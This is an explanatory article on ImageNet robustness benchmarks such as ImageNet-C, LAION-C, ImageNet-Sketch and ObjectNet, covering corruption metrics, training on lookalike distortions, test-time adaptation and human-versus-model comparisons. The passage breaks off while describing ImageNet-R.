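# ImageNet robustness test sets and effective robustness

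## What these test sets measure

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. Researchers have long trained and graded classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ImageNet robustness test sets reuse ImageNet's class names but contain different kinds of labelled pictures. One set adds fog and noise to photographs, another consists of black-and-white sketches, and a third shows household objects lying at odd angles in people's kitchens. In this literature, a classifier is robust to the extent that it keeps its accuracy on such pictures. Most of the sets date from 2019 and 2020, and researchers still use them. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), for instance, uses three of them as its examples of changed test images.

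### The ImageNet task

The task comes from an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the dataset. They picked 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, from ImageNet's catalogue of 21,841 concepts. They queried image search engines for each class name in several languages, then paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each image showed that class. The class list has stayed the same since 2012. The dataset has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep private. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five labelling mistakes.

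Each image has one label, even when it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so the competition accepted an answer if the right label was among a model's five best guesses. Robustness papers mostly use the stricter top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which the model's highest-ranked class matches the label. Top-1 error is the remaining share. On the validation set, top-1 accuracy rose from 56.5% for AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner, to 82.9% for the best model tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Most researchers develop and test their models on the validation set, so papers often use "validation set" and "test set" for the same 50,000 images.

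### What a validation score leaves out

The organisers collected the validation images in the same way as the training images, so a high score supports only a narrow conclusion. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) states that a small test error certifies performance on new samples from exactly the same distribution, meaning the source from which both sets of images are random samples.

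ImageNet's images share regularities that a classifier can exploit. Annotators were instructed to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings" (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020, *The Many Faces of Robustness*). Pictures on sites such as Flickr are ones their owners wanted to share, so odd angles, odd backgrounds and half-hidden objects are rare (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019, *ObjectNet*). Cows tend to stand in green pasture, and a model may answer "cow" mainly because of the grass (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*). Test cows from the same source stand on grass too, so this shortcut works there about as well as recognising the animal. The test score therefore cannot distinguish a model that relies on grass from one that recognises cows, whereas a picture of a cow on a beach could.

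Even a faithful attempt to copy the source can change the score. Recht and his co-authors repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, with Flickr photographs from a similar period and the original labelling instructions. The result was ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs that ought to have been interchangeable with the old ones. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points on it. To find out why, the team split the difference into three parts. Write $S$ for the old test set, $S'$ for the new one, $D$ and $D'$ for the distributions behind them, and $L$ for a model's error rate:

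$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Models score lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test set, and the drop has three possible sources: overfitting to the old test set through years of reuse, harder photographs in the new one, and sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. If overfitting drove the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. The remaining explanation is that the new photographs are a little harder, although they were collected to match the old ones. Keeping only the easiest candidate images recovered the original scores almost exactly.

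Researchers dispute how much harder ImageNetV2 is than the original ImageNet validation set. Engstrom and colleagues found statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was built and estimated that correcting for them shrinks the accuracy drop to about 3.6 points. If they are right, most of the original drop was a side effect of how the team selected images, which means even a careful team can change the score without realizing it.

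### Distribution shift, and two things that resemble it

A distribution shift, as the robustness literature mostly uses the term, is a change in the images that leaves the correct labels as they were. The stricter statistical name is covariate shift. With $X$ for the image and $Y$ for its label, the definition has two halves:

$$P_{\text{test}}(X) \neq P_{\text{train}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X)$$

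The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so a perfect classifier would lose no accuracy. A real classifier learns how labels relate to images only in the region its training photographs cover, and it extrapolates outside that region.

The second half of the definition needs checking, because a set of unrecognisable pictures would lower anyone's score. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed for correctness. Human scores are a further check. Barbu and colleagues put human accuracy on ObjectNet, their set of household objects, at around 95%, based on preliminary results from seven annotators. For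 ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard model gets wrong, its makers estimate an accuracy of about 90% for their own graduate students.

Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while the look of each class stays the same. In the notation of *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), $p(y)$ changes and the distribution of features given the class does not. Label shift can change a model's overall accuracy even when its accuracy on each class stays the same. For example, a model that correctly names 95% of triceratops images and 60% of terrier images scores 77.5% on an even mixture of the two, but 63.5% on a mixture with nine terriers to every triceratops.

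The usual term for the appearance of new classes is semantic shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as the appearance at test time of classes that the training data did not contain. The 2,000 images of ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A, show such classes. ImageNet has a triceratops class but no Tyrannosaurus class, so none of the 1,000 answers is right for a picture of a Tyrannosaurus, and the best possible result is low confidence. A large literature calls this task "out-of-distribution detection", which can be confused with the accuracy figures that robustness papers report. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* writes semantic shift as $P_{\text{test}}(Y) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y)$, but a change in class frequencies alone would also satisfy this formula.

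In robustness papers, in-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on test images collected in the same way as the training images, such as the ImageNet validation set for a model trained on ImageNet. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set that differs from the training images in style, source or quality but contains only classes the model knows. Papers tend to report both because, for many distribution shifts, models fall close to a straight line when their OOD accuracy is plotted against their ID accuracy on suitably rescaled axes.

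### Natural and synthetic shifts

Taori and his co-authors divide distribution shifts by how they arise. A synthetic shift modifies existing images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard example, ImageNet-C, in which a program applies corruptions such as fog to validation photographs. The fog pattern differs for each picture and has five levels of thickness. A natural shift uses unmodified images from a different source. For ObjectNet, paid workers photographed objects in their homes, using rooms, poses and camera angles that the researchers had picked at random.

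A shift is called "natural" if no program altered the pictures for the test, whatever they show. For example, a Flickr photograph of an embroidered lighthouse counts as a natural shift.

The two kinds differ in how easily a drop in accuracy can be explained. With fog, the experimenter has the same photograph with and without it, so any loss of accuracy comes from the fog. The embroidered lighthouse has no matching photograph, so the best available comparison is with ordinary ImageNet photographs of lighthouses. The number of classes matters for this comparison.

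### Why the classes must match

Several of the test sets cover only part of ImageNet's class list. ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions, has 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the rest partly because renditions of some things, such as radiators, are hard to find, and partly because it is unreasonable to expect anyone to tell similar classes apart in some renditions, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers in cartoons. Leaving out these hard distinctions makes the task easier, separately from any effect of the change in style.

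ResNet-50, a 50-layer network commonly used as a reference model, has a top-1 accuracy of 76.1% on the full validation set, by Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R is 36.1%, which is 40 points lower. But ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, and on ordinary validation photographs of those classes the model reaches 92.1%. The loss associated with the change from photographs to renditions is therefore 56 points, 16 more than the comparison with the full validation set gives.

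The remedy is class subsampling. The experimenter keeps only the validation images whose classes also occur in the shifted set, and restricts the model's answers to those classes on both test sets. The restriction matters because a model choosing among 1,000 classes has 999 possible wrong answers, while one choosing among 200 has 199. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) follows this procedure and uses the name "ImageNet-200" for the matching part of the validation set. For a 200-class shifted set, subsampling removes a large label shift, in which the frequency of 800 classes falls to zero, and leaves the change in the images.

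ObjectNet accuracy should also be compared with ImageNet accuracy on the same classes. ImageNet shares only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes, so an ImageNet model has no correct label for the other 200. The shared classes contain 18,574 of ObjectNet's 50,000 images, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Barbu and his co-authors found these classes slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so a comparison with full ImageNet accuracy would slightly overstate the drop rather than understate it. Because readers can't tell in advance which way a class mismatch will skew the result, they have good reason to distrust any published drop that doesn't state its class list.

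ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch avoid this problem. Like the validation set, both have 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, though some pictures are reused with slight changes. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-Sketch, gives this match in size and classes as one reason for building it.

### Models that learn from captions

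Everything so far assumes a model that learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captions, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. OpenAI gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the web and fed them to the networks in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch, the training program computes the similarity of every image vector to every text vector, then adjusts both networks to make the true pairs more similar and the billion or so false pairings less similar. To classify a new picture, the user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a strawberry", runs the sentences through the text network, and picks the class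 whose vector is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model receives the names of the classes but no labelled examples of them. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which had learned from all 1.28 million labelled images.

The wording of the sentences affects CLIP's accuracy. ImageNet has separate classes for the construction crane and the bird, and the word "crane" alone fits both. Putting the class name into the sentence "a photo of a {label}" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5. A CLIP score on any of these test sets therefore depends on both the model and the sentences used.

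Class subsampling is simple for a zero-shot model such as CLIP, since the experimenter only has to supply a shorter list of class names. The term "in-distribution" (ID) fits CLIP less well. Its training images did not come from the ImageNet procedure, so the ImageNet validation set is not a fresh sample from its training distribution, though researchers commonly still treat it as the ID test.

### The main test sets

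The validation set stands first in the table because the others are departures from it.

| Test set | Year | Images | Classes | How made | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 2012 | 50,000 | 1,000 | Web photographs, checked by crowd workers | Russakovsky and colleagues |
| ImageNetV2 | 2019 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New Flickr photographs, collected by the original procedure | Recht and colleagues |
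| ImageNet-C | 2019 | 50,000 in each of 75 versions | 1,000 | Validation images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at 5 strengths | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white results of "sketch of" image searches, cleaned by hand | *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* |
| ObjectNet | 2019 | 50,000 | 313 (113 shared with ImageNet) | Photographs by workers at home, with random background, rotation and viewpoint | Barbu and colleagues |
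| ImageNet-A | 2019 | 7,500 | 200 | Unmodified web photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassify | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | 30,000 | 200 | Renditions, mainly from Flickr, checked by crowd workers and graduate students | Hendrycks and colleagues |

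## ImageNet-C: artificial image corruptions

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, deliberately damaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs to apply 15 kinds of damage, which they call corruptions, that occur in ordinary pictures.

### The 15 corruptions and the training rule

The table sorts the corruptions into four groups, following Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, and lists the causes that Hendrycks and Dietterich give.

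| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (dim light), shot noise (light arrives in discrete units), impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (the camera moves), zoom (the camera rushes toward the object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost (ice crystals on the lens), fog |
| Digital | Brightness, contrast, elastic distortion (small regions stretch or shrink), pixelation, JPEG compression |

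Each program has five severity settings, which gives 75 damaged versions of every photograph and 3.75 million test images in all. Some researchers leave out the strongest settings. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, drops severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. If people can't find the object either, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model.

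Researchers may train a model on ImageNet, any other data and other distortions, such as uniform noise, but they should not train it on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. If they do, they should say so. Earlier experiments had shown that networks trained on one type of blur did not generalize to other types, so a model trained on all 15 corruptions could score well and still fail on a sixteenth. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and oversaturated colour).

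### Corruption error

The quantity of interest is a model's average accuracy over the corruptions it might meet. With $f$ for the model, $c$ for a corruption and $(x, y)$ for an image and its label, Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

where $C$ stands for the corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is a different quantity: accuracy under the worst small change that an attacker can find for that particular model.

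The published score does not use these real-world weights, which nobody knows. It gives all 15 corruptions a place in a plain average, after adjusting for their difficulty, since fog hides more than a change in brightness does. The yardstick is AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

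and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction.

Suppose a model's error rates on fog, from the lightest setting to the heaviest, are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The sums are 250 and 395, so the model's corruption error on fog is 250/395, or 63%. It makes 63% as many mistakes as AlexNet, but its actual error rate on the foggy pictures is 50%. People often misread mCE as an actual error rate. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% yet classifies 39.2% of the corrupted images correctly.

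Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise. One extra percentage point of error at every severity therefore adds 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness but only 1.1 points for impulse noise.

### Where mCE and relative mCE disagree

A model can have a good mCE simply because it is good at ImageNet. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's error on clean images before they divide:

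$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. It measures how much accuracy a model loses to corruption, relative to AlexNet's loss. In the fog example, suppose the model has ResNet-50's clean error of 23.9%, while AlexNet's is 43.5%. Subtracting clean error at each severity reduces the sums to 130.5 and 177.5, so the relative corruption error is 74%, which is worse than the 63% without the subtraction.

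For real models the two scores can point in opposite directions. All the figures below are percentages from Hendrycks and Dietterich.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
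| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 beats AlexNet by 23 points on mCE but is slightly worse on relative mCE. AlexNet's error, averaged over all 75 corrupted versions, is about 79%, which is 35 points above its clean error. ResNet-50's is about 61%, which is 37 points above its clean error. ResNet-50 gets more corrupted images right because it is more accurate on clean images, but corruption raises both networks' error by about the same amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

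That conclusion covers one line of networks. DenseNet and ResNeXt, which combine features from many layers or parallel branches, have better relative mCE, and their larger versions improve further. The best model that Wang and colleagues tested is BEiTv2-L, a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It has an mCE of 28.6% and a relative mCE of 29.7%, and it classifies 77.8% of corrupted images correctly, against 87.4% of clean ones.

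Relative mCE can also mislead, because a classifier that guesses at random does equally badly on clean and corrupted images and so gets a perfect score of zero. For choosing a classifier that must work in bad weather, mCE or plain accuracy is a better measure. Relative mCE is useful for testing whether a design handles corruption better than its clean accuracy would suggest, but only when considered alongside the clean error.

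### Training on lookalikes

Models may not be trained on the 15 corruptions, but a permitted distortion can closely resemble a forbidden one. After 2019, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) became the usual way to improve ImageNet-C scores. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested how much of the improvement came from such resemblance.

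The first experiment was small and used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. None of the augmentations included motion blur, yet models trained on shifted and rotated copies did much better on motion blur than models trained without augmentation. Colour changes did not help. The augmentation method overlays several altered copies of a picture, and overlaying slightly shifted copies makes the picture look blurred.

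To measure the resemblance, the team fed pictures through a network with and without a given alteration and recorded the average change in its last hidden layer. That change, $f(t)$, serves as a fingerprint of the alteration $t$. They then drew a large sample $A$ from an augmentation scheme $p_a$ and looked for the member closest to the average fingerprint of a corruption $p_c$:

$$d(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

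The formula takes the minimum because a network needs very few training examples similar to a corruption. When the team trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none. Across 512 augmentation schemes, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

Mintun and his co-authors then built ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ ("C-bar") from the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least similar to those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard of blank squares and wave patterns. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 did equally well on both tests, and they fixed the selection method before looking at any augmentation results. The figures below are plain average errors in percent, with the improvement over the ordinary model in brackets. They differ slightly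 from other papers' numbers because Mintun and his co-authors applied the corruptions in memory, whereas the published ImageNet-C files are also lightly JPEG-compressed.

| ResNet-50 training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 (3.1) | 55.7 (2.0) |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 (8.8) | 56.6 (1.1) |
| AugMix | 49.2 (8.9) | 52.4 (5.3) |
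| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 (17.1) | 48.3 (9.4) |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, and AugMix, which blends chains of varied alterations, are nearly tied on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$, Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept more than half. Five models whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different architecture, showed no consistent loss on the new test, so it is unlikely that ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ is simply harder.

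Mintun and colleagues report weaknesses in their evidence. Their distance measure treats one of the new noise types as very different from impulse noise, although the two are conceptually alike. Without that noise type and the checkerboard, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2% against a baseline of 57.4%, so including or leaving out two of the ten corruptions can change a method's standing. Training on stylised images also did worse on the new test than on ImageNet-C, although stylisation resembles none of the corruptions. Still, the broad methods improved robustness to corruptions unlike any in ImageNet-C, so the gains from augmentation are partly real.

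ImageNet-C's extra corruptions do not solve this problem, because they resemble the main ones. Mintun and colleagues would prefer a validation set whose corruptions differ from those in the test set. ImageNet-C also leaves out some kinds of corruption. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) found two, "border" and "obstruction", that overlap with none of ImageNet-C's 15.

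### Adapting to the test images

Another objection is to the rule that a model must handle each corrupted image in isolation. In a hailstorm, a car's camera records hail in every frame, and a hospital scanner with a quirk leaves the same artifact in every image. Schneider and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C underestimates how well models could perform in such settings, because they could adapt to the corruption without labels.

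Their method uses batch normalisation, a component of most image networks of that period. At each such layer the network subtracts a mean from its internal signals and divides by their spread, and it normally uses values that it stored during training. Fog shifts the signals, so the stored values no longer fit. Schneider and his co-authors re-estimate them from the test images. With $\mu_s$ for the stored mean, $\mu_t$ for the mean of $n$ test images, and $N$ for the weight given to the stored value, the corrected mean is

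$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

and the spread follows the same pattern. With all 50,000 images of one corruption and severity available, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. Eight images brought it to 65.0%, and even one image to 71.4%. Across 25 architectures the typical gain was around ten points. The network's weights stayed as they were, so much of the information it needed must have survived the corruption.

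The gain from adaptation depends on the test images sharing one type of corruption. With all corruptions and severities shuffled together, adaptation reduced error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. It did not help on ImageNet-A, where error stayed above 99%. It also barely helped a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, whose mCE was 51.7% without adaptation and 51.6% with it. A larger network with the same pretraining got slightly worse.

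Later methods also update some of the network's parameters during testing, usually to make its predictions more confident. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) describes how this can make networks collapse and assign every picture to the same class. The problem persists when images arrive one at a time. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C images in this setting. Tent, a widely used method from 2021, averaged 24.1% accuracy over the 15 corruptions and 1.5% on fog. Their own method averaged 49.6%. Before testing, it uses the classifier's weights and one synthetic image per class to work out where each class's features should lie. It then moves the features of the test images toward those points. On fog, recent competing methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs, while theirs never collapsed.

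Schneider and colleagues ask researchers to report adapted scores next to unadapted ones, which seems right as long as the two are kept separate. An adapted score applies when a model receives a steady stream of similarly corrupted images. A photo app that receives one image from each user has no such stream, so the unadapted score is the relevant one.

### LAION-C: corruptions that the web does not contain

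The most important objection to using ImageNet-C on recent models is that their training data already contains similar corruptions. ImageNet's photographs are mostly clean, so corrupted images were new to models trained on it, but the web is full of blurry, grainy and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, an open collection of web images with captions, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar damage. They argue that a high ImageNet-C score from a model with web-scale training may reflect familiarity with the corruptions. Wang and colleagues raise the same worry about CLIP models.

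Li and her co-authors do not count how many such pictures LAION contains. Mintun's mixture experiment suggests that a small number could be enough, since a network can learn to handle impulse noise when only a tiny share of its training examples are noisy.

Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic:** small tiles, each a patch of another picture with a matching average colour, replace the image.
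- **Glitched:** blocks of the image slide sideways, and the colour channels come apart.
- **Vertical lines:** short coloured strokes redraw the picture.
- **Geometric shapes:** 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars lie on top, and cover 62% to 93% of the object.
- **Stickers:** 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover 66% to 92% of the object.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** a 14-by-14 grid of cells becomes alternately lighter and darker.

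Each corruption has five intensity levels, tuned so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance at the highest level. To compare models with people, the team merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and tool, and picked 273 unambiguous photographs for each broad class. The corrupted versions of these photographs make up a test set of 131,040 images.

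Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C lies further from LAION than ImageNet-C does. First, the search found images resembling the older corruptions. Second, the test sets differ in difficulty, with scores across their suite of 58 models levelling off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but spreading widely on LAION-C. Third, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. FID compares the average and variability of two image collections' features, here as represented by a CLIP model.

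The difficulty argument is the weakest of the three, because an image can be hard without being unfamiliar, and the team chose the intensity levels to be hard. FID is more direct evidence, but it also depends on image content, and LAION-C covers only 16 classes. Still, all three arguments support the same conclusion, and photographs covered by a thousand geometric shapes are probably rare on the web.

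To check whether the distorted images still hold enough information to classify them, the team fine-tuned a large vision transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, but reached only 47.7% at the highest mosaic level. The paper gives two conflicting starting accuracies for stickers and for geometric shapes, so the separate figures for those two distortions are somewhat uncertain.

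### People against models on LAION-C

For the human baseline, 19 students each classified 600 pictures in a darkened laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons, and earned bonuses for high scores. Each student worked on two of the six distortions, so only about six people saw each one. The "best human" column below therefore combines the best individual score on each distortion. The figures, from Li and colleagues, are percent accuracy averaged over the five intensity levels.

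| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 28.0 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 18.8 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 23.4 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 21.2 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
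| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 7.0 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 19.9 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The two EVA models, vision transformers that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images, both beat the best human score by more than ten points. The multimodal chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between the average and the best human on a subset of 48,000 images. Both chat models date from 2024, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

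The best models' lead over people on unfamiliar corruptions comes from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitches together, the best human scores average 64.0%, against 63.3% for EVA02-L and 57.7% for EVA-G. People also beat every model at the strongest level of vertical lines. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than that of Li and her co-authors, who see a new era in which the best models match or outperform people on unfamiliar corruptions.

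On the stickers, models may win by reading the background. When patches hide nine tenths of a boat, the strip of water that remains still favours "boat", and a person who is looking for the boat may ignore it. To test for such differences, the team calculated error consistency, which measures whether two observers make mistakes on the same pictures:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. $\kappa$ is 1 when the mistakes are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0 to about 0.4 between people and models. Some of the models' mistakes would be odd for a person to make. For example, GPT-4o called one mosaic of a fruit a butterfly because many of the tiles showed butterflies.

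### Whether users need any of this

Cameras do not produce distortions like those in LAION-C. Li and colleagues use them to represent unforeseen problems, assuming that a model that handles stickers will also handle whatever goes wrong in use. That is plausible, but their experiments do not test it on real faults. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether gains on the ordinary corruptions carry over to natural photographs. Mintun and colleagues suggest that they do when the artificial damage looks like the real damage. If so, LAION-C's unusual distortions are useful for detecting whether a model is already familiar with a corruption, but a poor guide to how it will perform on images from a security camera in the rain.

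ImageNet-C is closer to what users encounter, and web-scale training has not eliminated models' sensitivity to such corruptions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust. The edits changed the models' internal representations of a picture and lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on them. It hardly matters to users whether a model handles compressed pictures well because it was trained on similar ones, since they want the right answer either way.

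For someone choosing a model for a particular use, the scores on individual corruptions are more useful than their average, mCE. The average gives frosted glass and JPEG compression the same weight, one fifteenth each, though most people upload far more compressed pictures than pictures taken through frosted glass. Someone choosing a model for a dashboard camera would learn more from the fog, snow and motion-blur scores, and more still from a few hundred labelled frames from the camera itself.

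## ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet: new images of the same classes

ImageNet-C alters photographs from the validation set, while ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet contain new pictures under ImageNet's class names. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R deliberately change the style of the picture, and ObjectNet deliberately changes the object's position and surroundings. Collecting new pictures also changes other things, and researchers disagree about how much of the drop in accuracy comes from them.

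### ImageNet-Sketch: drawings from an image search

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* introduced ImageNet-Sketch. Its images come from Google Images searches for "sketch of" plus each of the 1,000 class names, restricted to black and white results. The researchers took 100 results per class, then deleted by hand any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 remained, they made up the difference with flipped and rotated copies.

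The cleaning missed some faults. When Hendrycks and colleagues reused the drawings for ImageNet-R, they removed mirrored duplicates, pitch-black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which the original team had collected incorrectly. The ImageNet-Sketch paper gives the size of the set as 50,000 images, while the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 50,889. The paper's results fit the larger number. It reports 12.04% accuracy for AlexNet, which classified 6,123 sketches correctly. Those 6,123 are 12.03% of 50,889 images but 12.25% of 50,000.

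AlexNet reaches 56.5% on the validation photographs, so it loses about 44 points on sketches. The team built the set to test a training method, patch-wise adversarial regularisation (PAR). PAR attaches a small extra classifier to an early layer and trains it to predict the class from each small patch of the image. It also trains the network to make those predictions fail, so that the network has to combine information from across the image. PAR raised AlexNet's accuracy on sketches only to 13.06%, but it changed which sketches the network got right. Both versions were correct on 5,025 sketches, plain AlexNet alone on another 1,098, and the PAR version alone on another 1,617.

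Some of AlexNet's mistakes suggest that it responded to one part of the drawing. It classified a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop, and the PAR version got all three right. The PAR version made mistakes in the other direction, classifying three keyboards, two of them with missing keys, as crossword puzzles.

### ImageNet-R: art, toys and tattoos

ImageNet-R covers many more styles than ImageNet-Sketch. Hendrycks and his co-authors searched mainly on Flickr, with terms such as "cartoons", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "plush objects", "sculptures", "tattoos" and "video game". Crowd workers filtered the results with a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface, and graduate students then checked the remaining images. They also added the usable drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two sets share images and their scores are not fully independent.

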